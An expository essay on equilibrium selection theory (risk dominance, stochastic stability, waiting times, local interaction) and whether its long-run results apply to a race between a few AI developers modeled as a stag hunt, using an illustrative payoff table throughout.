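# Do long-run evolutionary results on equilibrium selection apply to a one-time AI race among a few actors?

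## The AI race as a stag hunt, and the meaning of risk dominance

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that studies which outcome players reach when more than one is stable. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player can gain by changing only their own action. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and Nash's condition doesn't select among them. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and H. Peyton Young, in a paper of the same year, found a way to select one when players play the same game repeatedly. The players mostly choose the best response to the others' current behaviour, but occasionally do something else. If these departures are rare enough, players in simple two-action games spend almost all of their time, over a long enough run, at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

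The result matters for artificial intelligence because competition among AI developers can be modeled as a stag hunt, or assurance game. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if the others hold back and to press ahead if they do not. The risk-dominant equilibrium can be the one in which everyone presses ahead, even though all would do better if everyone held back. If repeated play ends at that equilibrium, AI developers might be expected to race, but this depends on whether the theorems' assumptions fit a race among a few laboratories and states. Checking the fit first requires an exact definition of the game.

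### The game

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) retells the story by Rousseau that gives the game its name. Each hunter in a group decides separately whether to help the others hunt a stag or go off alone to hunt hares. A hunter can catch hares without help, but the chance of catching the stag rises with the number of hunters who stay. Scholars of international relations use the same game to model the security dilemma, in which states arm because each fears that the others will.

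In the AI version two laboratories (or two states) each choose between two actions. To restrain is to hold back risky AI development, and to race is to press ahead with it. Four numbers, the payoffs, record how good each combination is for the laboratory whose choice appears in the row:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **Race** | c = 3 | d = 2 |

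The game is symmetric, so the other laboratory faces the same table. The game is a stag hunt if a > c, which makes restraint the better response to restraint, and d > b, which makes racing the better response to racing. The numbers are the running example, and nobody has measured the actual payoffs. They match a stag hunt that van Damme (2002) uses in *Strategic Equilibrium* to explain risk dominance. That stag hunt is a slight variant of one by the game theorist Robert Aumann.

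Suppose now that a laboratory thinks the other will restrain with probability p. On average restraining earns it pa + (1 − p)b, and racing earns it pc + (1 − p)d. Restraint pays more when p(a − c) is larger than (1 − p)(d − b), which rearranges to

p > (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

The right-hand side is the restraint threshold. In the running example it equals 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A laboratory that thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to show restraint therefore has a higher expected payoff from racing (2.6) than from restraint (2.4), even though it likes mutual restraint best.

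The formula uses only two differences. The first, a − c, is what a laboratory loses if it alone abandons mutual restraint, which is 1 in the example. The second, d − b, is what it loses if it alone abandons mutual racing, which is 2. A laboratory therefore loses twice as much by leaving the bad equilibrium on its own as by leaving the good one, and that ratio is the only reason to call racing the safer choice.

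### Two equilibria and two ways of ranking them

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. A laboratory that abandons mutual restraint alone sees its payoff drop from 4 to 3, and one that abandons mutual racing alone drops from 2 to 0, so neither has a reason to move first. Nash argued for his concept on the grounds that a prediction about rational players should still hold when the players know it. Both equilibria meet this condition, so it does not select between them. Game theorists have since added stricter tests, such as those that rule out equilibria resting on threats nobody would carry out, but van Damme and Carlsson point out that these do not help either. In a stag hunt, a player who departs alone from either equilibrium is strictly worse off, and equilibria with that property pass every established test.

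John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to close the gap in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. According to van Damme, they wanted a theory that recommends exactly one course of play in every game, gives no player a reason to depart from it, and depends only on the game's mathematical structure. The last requirement is strong because it prevents the players' history from influencing the solution.

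Their theory uses two criteria. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium that is better for every player, which in the running example is mutual restraint, since 4 > 2. Risk dominance is for players who know that one of two equilibria will come about, do not know which, and have only their own interest to reason from. Harsanyi and Selten imagine an onlooker who tries to forecast what each laboratory will do. The onlooker cannot see how likely a laboratory thinks mutual restraint is, and so treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. A laboratory restrains only if its value is above 2/3, which happens in a third of the cases. If each laboratory forecasts the other in the same way, it expects restraint with probability 1/3, far below the 2/3 it would need, and both race. (Harsanyi and Selten add a procedure that adjusts such first guesses until they are consistent with one another.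 In this game it changes nothing.)

In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses, where each loss is what a player gives up when that player alone deviates from it. The product is (2 − 0) × (2 − 0) = 4 for mutual racing and (4 − 3) × (4 − 3) = 1 for mutual restraint. When the game is symmetric, it is enough to compare the single losses, 2 > 1, or to check which action does best against an opponent who is equally likely to race or show restraint. Here racing earns 2.5 on average and restraint earns 2. Racing is risk dominant exactly when the restraint threshold is above one half.

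Risk dominance also has a geometric version, and this is the version that matters for the 1993 theorems. In a square whose sides give the probability that each laboratory restrains, restraint is the best choice for both only in the corner where both probabilities exceed 2/3, which covers 1/9 of the square. Racing is best for both in a region covering 4/9, and in the remaining 4/9 their best choices differ. Van Damme's short explanation of why learning and evolution tend to favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, here racing, is that a process subject to random disturbances has more room to settle in its larger region and needs a bigger push to leave it.

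Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to explain why someone might give weight to risk dominance even when another outcome is better for everybody. You win $10,000 if a stranger, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But if you go by expected money, accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent confident that the stranger will accept too. They believe that many people would hesitate even after talking with the stranger.

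Promises of restraint are unreliable in the running example, because a laboratory that intends to race has as much reason to make them as one that intends to keep them. The racing laboratory earns 3 if it persuades the other to restrain and only 2 if it does not. Van Damme cites Aumann for the general conclusion that talk before play cannot create trust where none existed.

However, risk dominance ignores how much the players would gain by coordinating on restraint, which most people would care about. Only the two payoff differences count, so adding the same amount to both payoffs that a laboratory receives when the other restrains does not affect which outcome is risk dominant. If we add 100, for example, mutual restraint is worth 104, a lone racer gets 103, and mutual racing is still worth 2. The threshold remains 2/3 and racing remains risk dominant, although each player would now gain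 102 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint. It would be odd to treat risk dominance alone as a forecast of what sensible people would do in that game.

Harsanyi and Selten, who invented risk dominance, gave precedence to payoff dominance where the two criteria conflict, so in 1988 they would have picked mutual restraint in the running example. They were uneasy about this ranking, and Harsanyi reversed it in 1995. Van Damme finds their arguments for the original ranking not fully convincing, and he and Carlsson object that the usual case for payoff dominance comes close to assuming that players reason as a group. The objection seems fair, but risk dominance needs support too. The long-run theorems are one attempt to provide it, and the theory of global games, which starts from slight uncertainty about the payoffs, is another.

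### AI development as a cooperation problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, brought the same algebra into the literature on AI governance in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. In their terms, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes testing systems and being willing to delay a release, even if it competes in every other respect. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that it might not.

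Askell and colleagues first describe a problem bleaker than a stag hunt. In their race to the bottom on safety, every company gains by cutting its safety investment, and in the only equilibrium much or all of the value of cooperation is lost. But their definition of a collective action problem is wider. An older definition required that each party do better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Theirs requires only that not cooperating looks better "given what we expect others will do". This includes a company that would gladly hold back and races only because it expects its rivals to race.

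They then use the payoffs a, b, c and d and the probability p to reach the condition for restraint derived above. They call the restraint threshold a minimum trust threshold. Cooperation becomes more attractive with more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation (a), a smaller loss for the lone cooperator (b), a smaller prize for the lone defector (c), and a worse result when everyone defects (d). In their view, solving the problem means changing payoffs and expectations until mutual cooperation is rational. Repetition can help, because betrayal is worth less when companies can retaliate later. A game in which defection was always the better choice can then come to resemble a stag hunt. They regard the stag hunt as the easier problem, since every change that would solve that harsher game would also solve the stag hunt.

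Which equilibrium is risk dominant depends on the payoffs. In the running example, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, where neither equilibrium risk dominates the other, with any one of four changes: raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 5, raising the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 1, cutting the lone racer's from 3 to 2, or cutting the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. If racing by any laboratory exposed all of them to a disaster with an expected loss of 2 each, b, c and d would all fall by 2 while a stayed the same. The threshold would then drop to 2/5, making mutual restraint both payoff dominant and risk dominant. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real race. But they show that racing is not risk dominant in every stag hunt, so anyone who applies the theorems to AI needs a view about the payoffs as well as the kind of game.

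Askell and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this picture. Real cooperation comes in degrees, a company may underinvest in safety without having decided to, and rivals may misread one another. They also leave open whether AI development will produce a collective action problem at all. Felstead (2025) still quotes their definition in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of how American antitrust law could make room for safety cooperation among today's leading laboratories.

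If the lone racer's payoff is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint, say 5 instead of 3, racing is the better action whatever the other laboratory does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma with only one equilibrium, so the problem of equilibrium selection doesn't arise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show how the level of danger can determine whether it does. They wrote shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium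 when the risk is low, pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high, and both are equilibria in between.

A theory of equilibrium selection is needed only in that middle band. Treating the AI race as a stag hunt assumes that the race lies there, and the following chapters are based on that assumption but include no argument for it. Someone who believes that racing is the better choice regardless of what rivals do can predict a race without any theorem about the long run.

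### Convention, best reply, mistake and period

The theorems concern a game that people play repeatedly. If ten colleagues in an office all use the same one of two equally good messaging apps, and nobody would gain by switching alone, the office has a convention. They could as easily have all used the other app. The two conventions of the AI game are all-restrain and all-race.

A best reply is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others are doing now. For a new colleague, it is the app that most of the office already uses. It doesn't depend on what the others might do later or how they would respond to a change. For a laboratory in the running example, the best reply is to copy the other laboratory.

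A mistake is a move that departs from the player's usual rule, such as opening the less popular app out of curiosity or because the usual one is down. Theorists also call it a mutation, and its small probability is the mistake rate. A mistake in this sense need not be an error of judgement. If a laboratory paused on principle while all its rivals raced, the pause would count as a mistake.

A period is one round in which the players may revise what they do. In the office example, it might be a month. The worked examples for AI developers use a quarter of a year, so ten years of racing or restraint contain 40 periods.

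## What Kandori, Mailath, Rob and Young proved

The two 1993 papers reach the same result through different models. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, players see what everyone is doing now, while in Young's they see a small sample of what others did in the past.

### Ten students and two computers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob introduce their model with a dormitory of ten students who each use one of two computers and repeatedly meet to work together. Two students who both have the better computer gain 2 each from a meeting, two who both have the worse one gain 1 each, and a mixed pair gains nothing. Everyone meets everyone else, so if a share x of the students has the better computer, its users gain 2x per meeting on average and users of the worse one gain 1 − x. The better computer is therefore the best reply when x is above 1/3, which here means at least four users.

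The students change computers under three assumptions. The first is inertia. Computers are expensive, so not every student reconsiders in every period. The second is myopia, which means that a student who does reconsider chooses the best reply to what the others are using now. Kandori, Mailath and Rob defend myopia by arguing that if only a few people change at a time, a choice that works today will probably keep working for a while. The third is that each student has a small probability of making a mistake, independently of the others. One interpretation of these mistakes is turnover, where a student moves out and a newcomer arrives with whichever computer they own.

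Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, combines the same three ingredients in one rule. A player keeps the old choice with probability ν, plays a best reply with probability (1 − ν)(1 − ε), and picks at random with probability (1 − ν)ε. Here ν measures inertia and ε is the error probability.

Without mistakes, the outcome depends only on how many students start with the better computer. If four or more do, the rest gradually join them, but if three or fewer do, they gradually give it up. Once the dormitory reaches either convention, it stays there forever.

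With mistakes, neither convention lasts forever, but the better computer is harder to displace. If everyone has the worse computer, four students switching by mistake are enough to make the better one the best reply, and the other six will follow. It takes seven mistakes to move everyone the other way, because only then will the remaining three want to switch. If each student ends up with the wrong computer with probability ε, the probability of four mistakes in one period is roughly ε⁴ and that of seven is roughly ε⁷, which is far smaller when ε is small.

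To turn this into shares of time, use the fact that over a long run the dormitory must leave the better computer as often as it returns to it. Yildiz, in *Learning*, a set of lecture slides for a course at MIT, writes this balance as

(share of time with the better) / (share with the worse) = (chance of leaving the worse) / (chance of leaving the better).

With ten students, the right-hand side grows like 1/ε³, because 7 − 4 = 3. The table gives illustrative figures, calculated exactly from the model, for the case where all ten reconsider in every period. Each figure is the share of time in which at least four students have the better computer, which is enough to make it the best reply.

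| Probability of a mistake | Share of time |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 82.8% |
| 1/5 | 99.3% |
| 1/10 | 99.93% |
| 1/100 | 99.99994% |

In the top row, the students are in effect tossing coins, and the better computer leads only because ten tosses usually give at least four heads. As mistakes become rarer, the difference between four and seven matters more, and the share approaches 1.

The result also holds when the ten students reconsider one at a time. In *Population Games*, Blume (1995) has players revise singly at random moments, so the number using the better computer changes by at most one at each step. Over a long run, moves from three users to four must be as common as moves from four back to three, and the same is true of any two neighbouring numbers. This fixes the odds between each pair of neighbours, and multiplying those odds from zero users to ten gives the odds that everyone has the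 better computer rather than the worse one, which are ((1 − ε)/ε)³. At a mistake rate of one in ten, that is 729 to 1. The exponent is again 3 because it still takes four mistakes to move everyone to the better computer and seven to move them back, a difference of three.

### When the better convention loses

The dormitory ends up with the better computer nearly all the time, but this doesn't show that trial and error generally leads people to the best convention. In this example, when two people with different computers are paired, neither gains anything, so the two conventions differ only in how much people gain when everybody follows them. In a game like that, the convention that is better for everyone is also the risk-dominant one.

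Now suppose that the worse computer can read files made on the better one. Its owner gains 1.5 from meeting a user of the better computer, who still gains nothing. Everyone would still be best off if all had the better computer, since 2 > 1. But when a share x of people use the better computer, the worse one now earns its owner 1.5x + (1 − x) on average, and the better one earns more only if x is above 2/3. In a dormitory of ten, that means at least seven users, so it takes seven mistakes to overturn the worse convention but only four to overturn the better one. The percentages in the table for the better computer now apply to the worse one.

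The running example also has a threshold of 2/3, so ten laboratories with those payoffs would be in the same position as the students with the compatible computers. Four mistakes would be enough to move the laboratories from all restraining to all racing, and seven would be enough to move them back. If each laboratory made a mistake in one period out of ten, racing would be the best reply 99.93 per cent of the time over an unlimited run, even though every laboratory prefers mutual restraint.

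More generally, suppose there are N players and a restraint threshold q. Slightly more than (1 − q)N mistakes break all-restrain, and slightly more than qN break all-race. With 100 players and a threshold of 2/3, it takes 34 mistakes to break all-restrain and 67 to break all-race. All-race is harder to break exactly when q is above one half, which is also the condition for racing to be risk dominant, and this links the long-run theorem to risk dominance. There must be enough players, as Yildiz notes, because mistakes come in whole numbers and rounding can eliminate the difference in a small group.

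### One distribution for every starting point

The most surprising part of the result is that even a mistake rate of one in a million makes the starting point irrelevant, at least over an unlimited run. In the dormitory without mistakes, the starting point alone determined the outcome.

The model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next period depend only on the present state, which here is the number of students with each computer. If the mistake rate is positive, all ten students could err at once, so any state can follow any other in one period. By a standard theorem, the chain then has exactly one stationary distribution. Young explains this distribution as the share of the first T periods that the process spends in each state, as T grows without limit.

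We can see why the start cannot matter by comparing two copies of the dormitory, one where everyone begins with the better computer and one where everyone begins with the worse. In each period there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that both copies have the same number of people using the better computer. Because that chance recurs every period, this eventually happens with probability 1. From then on the odds are the same in both copies, so their different starts no longer affect what follows.

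The argument fails if the mistake rate is exactly zero, because two dormitories that begin in different conventions never reach the same state. The process then has many stationary distributions, which put all the time at one convention, all of it at the other, or any mixture of the two. Blume proves that as the mistake rate shrinks to zero, the unique stationary distribution at each positive rate converges to one of these. Very rare mistakes thus select one of the long-run patterns that are possible without mistakes. The states that keep a positive share of time in the limit are called stochastically stable.

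Dean Foster and Young defined stochastic stability in 1990, slightly before the two theorems. Biologists already had the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that can resist a small invasion once nearly everybody follows it. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young argue that this concept does not capture long-run stability in a system subject to random shocks. They also distinguish a stochastically stable state from an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Both conventions in the dormitory are attractors, since the students correct one or two mistakes, but only one is stochastically stable.

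*Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton 2008) credits the idea to Young's 1993 paper, but Foster and Young's earlier paper has priority. Blume writes that Foster and Young added noise to the behaviour of the population as a whole, while Kandori, Mailath, Rob and Young put it into each player's decision in 1993. This advance makes it possible to count how many people have to do something unusual.

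In these models, players actually make mistakes. Game theorists had long used small "trembles" to test whether an equilibrium would still make sense if players might slip. But Blume points out that those trembles exist only in the players' beliefs, whereas a mistake here changes what the other players see and may lead them to change as well. For a theorem of this kind to apply to AI, laboratories would have to depart from their usual policies from time to time, not just worry that one of them might.

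### Counting mistakes along trees

With two conventions, you only have to compare the fewest mistakes needed to move from the first to the second with the fewest needed to move back. With three or more, the path that takes the fewest mistakes from one convention to another may pass through a third, and comparing pairs is no longer enough. Young's general method, which builds on work by the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell, handles these cases.

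Picture each convention as a dot, with an arrow from each dot to every other. Each arrow has a resistance, which is the number of mistakes (or the share of players who must err) needed to move play along it. A tree rooted at a convention is a set of arrows in which exactly one arrow leaves every other dot and every path leads to the root. The total resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. A convention is stochastically stable if the smallest total among its trees is no larger than the smallest total for any other convention.

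Young works through an example about property in marriage. Women and men each propose that the woman, the man, or both jointly own the couple's property. If the proposals match, sole ownership gives 5 to the owner and 1 to the other partner, while joint ownership gives 3 to each. If they do not match, both partners get nothing.

Suppose the woman is by custom the sole owner, which gives the man a payoff of 1. If a share s of women propose joint ownership by mistake, a man expects 3s from proposing it too and 1 − s from following the custom, so he switches when s is above 1/4. If those women instead propose that men own everything, he expects 5s from proposing the same, and he switches when s is above 1/6. Joint ownership is harder to leave. A woman gets 3 under it and could get 5 as sole owner, so she switches only when more than 3/8 of men propose that women own everything. The same threshold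 applies to a man who could become sole owner.

The lowest total resistance of any tree for joint ownership is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. One of the two trees with this total runs from ownership by women to ownership by men and then to joint ownership. Joint ownership is stochastically stable because the lowest total for either kind of sole ownership is higher, at 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24. Young warns against taking the result too literally, but he thinks the reason for it is sound: a convention that leaves one side with very little is easy to dislodge, because it takes only a few departures to make the dissatisfied side want to change.

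The counting rule also applies to the AI game. With ten players and only two conventions, all-restrain and all-race, each tree has a single arrow. The resistance is 4 for the tree that leads to all-race and 7 for the tree that leads to all-restrain, so the rule selects all-race. If the actors had a third convention available, such as testing jointly while still competing on speed, comparing only restraint and racing might give the wrong answer. *The Evolution of Conventions* states that risk dominance and stochastic stability can select different equilibria in larger games.

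### Young's adaptive play

In the dormitory, the same ten students stay in touch and know what everyone uses. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) studies a game that recurs many times with different players each round. He shows that people can settle on a convention even without common knowledge of the game and with only a small amount of rationality.

Young calls the process adaptive play. In each round, a randomly drawn player from a large population fills each role in the game. Each player looks at a random sample of k of the last m rounds, uses it to predict what the opponent will do, and chooses the best reply. Sometimes a player experiments or makes a mistake instead. The round then enters the record and the oldest one drops out. The state of the system is now the record of the last m rounds, and a convention is a record in which the players chose the same equilibrium in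 all m rounds.

If nobody makes mistakes, the players reach a convention with probability 1, as long as their samples are sufficiently incomplete and best replies do not trap them in an endless cycle. Such a trap cannot occur in a stag hunt.

Seeing only part of the record of past play can help players settle on a convention. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, a student essay on Young's model, gives an example in which two people must coordinate on who yields to whom. If both yield or neither does, they both get nothing. Suppose each player sees the whole record and it contains only failures. Since the game is symmetric, both players draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. They both yield or both refuse, so they fail again, and this can go on forever. If they see different parts of the record, one may yield while the other does not, and a convention can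 begin.

Bokrantz also applies adaptive play to a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the running example. Without mistakes, people are more likely to end up hunting the stag together the more often they have hunted it in the rounds on record. With rare mistakes, hunting hares is the only stochastically stable convention, whatever the initial record.

A sample of ten rounds gives the same numbers as the dormitory example. If the record shows only restraint and four players in one role race by mistake in nearby rounds, a later player in the other role may draw all four mistakes. That player sees restraint in only six of the ten rounds, which is below 2/3, and races. If several players draw similar samples, their races also enter the record, and players in the original role start to respond to them. Eventually the whole record may consist of racing. Moving from racing to restraint takes seven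 mistakes, because a player must find at least seven cases of restraint in the sample. The mistakes can happen in different periods, as long as the memory is long enough for a later player to sample all of them.

Young's version seems in some ways to better describe how firms and governments learn about one another, since they usually have partial information about the past rather than a full view of the present. But it is less like the AI race in another respect, because its players are strangers drawn from a large population and none expects to face the same opponent again.

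The result also depends on the details of how players learn. Bokrantz describes a variant by the economist Sjaak Hurkens in which players sample past rounds with replacement, so they can draw the same round more than once. A player may then draw a single mistake several times and treat it as several pieces of evidence, so one mistake can be enough to overturn either convention in the stag hunt. Play then spends a positive share of time in each convention even as mistakes become rare, and the connection with risk dominance disappears. Blume describes this kind of analysis as fairly robust to how individuals behave. He is right for many changes to the model, but Hurkens's variant is an exception, even though it makes only a minor change to how players use old information.

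### Shares of time and single outcomes

Both theorems are about what happens when you take two limits in a particular order. First fix a positive mistake rate and let the number of periods grow without limit, which gives the stationary distribution. Then let the mistake rate shrink to zero and see where the distribution concentrates. Put more concretely, choose any share of time short of 100 per cent, say 99.9. If the mistake rate is low enough, players in a two-action stag hunt will spend at least that share of an unlimited run at the risk-dominant convention. (The group or the sample must be large enough for the mistake counts to differ.)

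The order of the limits matters. If the mistake rate is set to zero at the outset, the first few choices in the dormitory decide everything. For the same reason, a very low mistake rate does not make the theorem's prediction more reliable over a fixed number of periods. If mistakes are so rare that none happens during those periods, the players follow their best replies from wherever they began.

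The theorems therefore do not predict whether two laboratories choosing once will both race, or which convention a group will reach first. A group that begins with mutual restraint could stay there for a very long time and still conform to the theorems, as long as its periods of racing eventually became much longer. If everyone is restraining today, you can infer very little about the next ten years from the fact that the group will race 99.93 per cent of the time in an unlimited run.

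Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) shows that as long as mistakes continue, society occasionally switches from one convention to another, so play never settles permanently. Bokrantz's claim that the game "will settle" in the risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore looser than what Young proved. If racing were the risk-dominant convention, it would still break down repeatedly, but less often than restraint would.

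The theorems also do not show that racing is wise. Each player in these models makes a sensible short-term choice given what the others do, and no player compares the two conventions as a whole. Showing that a well-informed laboratory should choose the risk-dominant action in a single encounter would require a separate argument about what the laboratory ought to believe.

### The argument for an AI race in six premises

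To predict an AI race with these theorems, one would first have to show that the race is a stag hunt and that its payoffs make racing risk dominant. Given six further premises, it would follow that the actors will spend nearly all of their time racing, whether or not they begin with restraint. If one of the premises is false, the theorems imply neither racing nor restraint, and any prediction of which convention will prevail needs other grounds.

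1. The same game recurs. The actors face the same two choices with roughly the same payoffs, period after period. Different people may play in different rounds, as in adaptive play, but they must step into the same situation. A race in which every new generation of systems changes the payoffs would need a different analysis.

2. The actors reply to current or recent play. They do not restrain today in order to persuade a rival to restrain next year, and they do not plan around how others will react. Young considers this reasonable where the time scale is so long and the people so many that no individual can expect to have much effect on events. He also has players treat one another as anonymous, so that they learn from what people in general have done and not from the record of a particular opponent. Both assumptions look doubtful for a laboratory whose leaders know their main rivals by name.

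3. There are enough actors. Breaking all-race must take more mistakes than breaking all-restrain, and with two actors a single mistake can upset either convention. Wallace and Young (2015), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a handbook chapter that shares its title with the 1990 paper, describe the field as one about large populations of individuals who interact at random, in contrast to the small numbers of players in traditional game theory.

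4. Mistakes are rare, independent and equally likely everywhere. A laboratory is as likely to race by mistake when all the others restrain as it is to pause by mistake when all the others race, and one laboratory's mistake does not make another's more likely. Counting mistakes is a way of comparing probabilities only if the mistakes have similar probabilities. If laboratories departed from racing much more readily than from restraint, seven mistakes could be more likely than four.

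5. Every state can be left. However long everyone has raced or restrained, some sequence of moves must lead back to the other convention. If one actor could win the race for good, or if an accident could end it, the players might never return to the earlier states, and the long-run shares of time would depend on which ending came first.

6. The run is long compared with the waiting time. The actors must play for enough periods that mistakes can overturn both conventions many times, because only then do the actual shares of time come close to those in the stationary distribution. This premise pulls against the assumption that mistakes are rare. Lowering the mistake rate moves the risk-dominant convention's share closer to 100 per cent, but it also lengthens the wait before anything changes.

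## How long the long run takes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculated how long players might have to wait for the long-run result. With payoffs like those in the dormitory example and a mistake rate of 0.1, a group that starts at the worse convention takes an average of 78 periods to leave it if it has 10 players, 420 if it has 20, and 54,000 if it has 40.

You can check the first figure by hand. At least four of the ten players must err in the same period, which has a probability of 0.0128, so the average wait is 1/0.0128, or about 78 periods. About one group in eight, though, would leave within ten periods. A larger group needs more mistakes at once (7 out of 20, or 14 out of 40), and having more players who might make them does not come close to making up for the higher requirement.

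Kandori, Mailath and Rob concluded that, in terms of waiting time, their analysis best fits small groups, which would include a handful of AI developers. But their three waiting times are all for leaving the convention that is easier to leave. For ten laboratories with the payoffs of the running example, the wait to leave all-restrain (four mistakes) is again 78 periods, but the wait to leave all-race (seven mistakes) is about 110,000. At four periods a year, those waits are about 20 years and 27,000 years.

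The earlier figure of 99.93 per cent for racing follows from these two waits, since each spell of racing would last about 1,400 times as long as each spell of restraint.

### Radius and coradius

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, showed that one theorem answers both which convention prevails and how long it takes to prevail. The theorem uses two counts of mistakes, which Norman (2003) restates in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*.

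The radius measures how hard a convention is to leave. Every convention has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which best replies alone lead back to it. The radius is the smallest number of mistakes needed to move play out of this basin.

The coradius measures how hard the convention is to reach. It is the minimum number of mistakes needed to bring play to the convention from the worst starting point, which is the state where that minimum is largest.

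If a convention's radius is larger than its coradius C, it is the only stochastically stable convention. The expected wait to reach it then grows no faster than 1/ε^C as the mistake rate ε shrinks.

For the ten laboratories, all-race has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4, so it is the convention that prevails in the long run. The wait to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε⁴ as the mistake rate ε falls. Halving the mistake rate from 0.1 to 0.05 makes this wait about twelve times as long, from 78 periods to about 970. At lower mistake rates, the effect of halving approaches a factor of 2⁴, or 16. The wait to leave all-race grows like 1/ε⁷, so halving a low mistake rate makes it about 128 times as long.

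Ellison's theorem adds little to counting mistakes when there are only two conventions. It is more useful when a population can settle in intermediate states between conventions, because Ellison found that change is faster when it can happen in a series of small steps.

Suppose the laboratories have a third, halfway convention in which they test their systems jointly but still compete on speed. Moving directly from all-race to all-restrain takes seven simultaneous mistakes. Moving from all-race to the halfway convention takes four, and so does moving from there to all-restrain or back to all-race. The route through the halfway convention takes eight mistakes, but only four have to happen at once. After the first four, the laboratories stay at the halfway convention until four more coincide, and then they are about as likely to move to all-restrain as to return to all-race.

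Ellison allows for this with a modified coradius, which subtracts the radius of each intermediate convention from the number of mistakes along the route. Here it is 8 − 4 = 4, so the wait grows like 1/ε⁴ rather than 1/ε⁷. At a mistake rate of 0.1 these differ by a factor of 1,000, although the theorem describes only how waits grow, not their exact length.

The halfway convention helps much less if it is fragile. If two mistakes were enough to send the laboratories back to racing, the modified coradius would be 8 − 2 = 6, because they would usually slip back and have to start again. An agreement on joint testing would therefore speed up the move to restraint only if the others kept to it after one or two laboratories broke it. By the same arithmetic, a series of small cuts to safety work could take laboratories from restraint to racing sooner than a sudden break would, if each cut became normal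 before the next.

### Neighbours on a circle

When everyone responds to everyone, the wait for the long-run outcome soon becomes too long to matter as the population grows. With 100 players, a mistake rate of 0.1 and the payoffs of the running example, the population would take more than ten billion periods to leave even all-restrain, the less stable convention. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that historical factors largely determine play in such populations, so a group that has always restrained will in practice keep doing so.

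Ellison found a very different result when players respond only to a few neighbours. In a circle of laboratories, for example, each might respond only to the two beside it. If all restrain until two adjacent laboratories race by mistake, each of those two still has one neighbour that restrains and one that races. Half is below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so both keep racing. The laboratories on either side of the pair face the same split and start racing too. The cluster grows to four, then six, and eventually takes over the circle. If two adjacent laboratories restrain by mistake while all the others race, they face the same split and return to racing.

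Two adjacent mistakes are enough on a circle of any size. A larger circle has more places where they can happen, and clusters can grow in many places at once. The speed of change is therefore independent of population size, as Weidenholzer (2010) explains in his survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*.

The circle model poorly describes competition between AI developers, because a leading laboratory watches every rival that might overtake it, whether or not they are neighbors in a network. Weidenholzer warns against using the attractive properties of the local model to defend predictions about a global model. The two models can predict different outcomes when there are more than two actions.

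Who interacts with whom also matters when real people play. In the experiment in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), fixed groups of three soon settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, study a model between these two extremes. Players on a circle respond to their two neighbours and to two other players drawn at random from the whole population. The risk-dominant action, like racing in the running example, is the best reply if at least two of these four use it. Without mistakes, a small cluster of players using the risk-dominant action would usually shrink and disappear. But Ellison and colleagues prove that with a mistake rate above 0.065, most of the population adopts it within a time that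 does not grow with the number of players. Change can therefore be rapid without purely local interaction, as long as mistakes are common enough.

### Frequent mistakes in a large population

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, go further and remove the neighbours altogether. In the version of their model that is closest to an AI race, everyone sees what the whole population is doing. Players revise one at a time and follow a logit rule, which means that a mistake becomes less likely the more it costs. With the payoffs of the running example, a laboratory that sees a share x of the others racing will itself race with probability

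1 / (1 + e^(β(1 − 3x))).

The number β measures how closely players follow their payoffs. If nobody is racing, x is 0 and the formula gives the chance that a laboratory races by mistake, which Kreindler and Young call the initial error rate.

This rate matters because racing spreads only when the share of revising laboratories that choose to race exceeds the share already racing. Suppose the initial error rate is 2 per cent. When 5 per cent of a large population are racing, only about 3.5 per cent of those who revise choose to race, so racing declines. If every laboratory starts by restraining, the share racing rises to just under 3 per cent and stalls, and only an unlikely coincidence would push it much higher.

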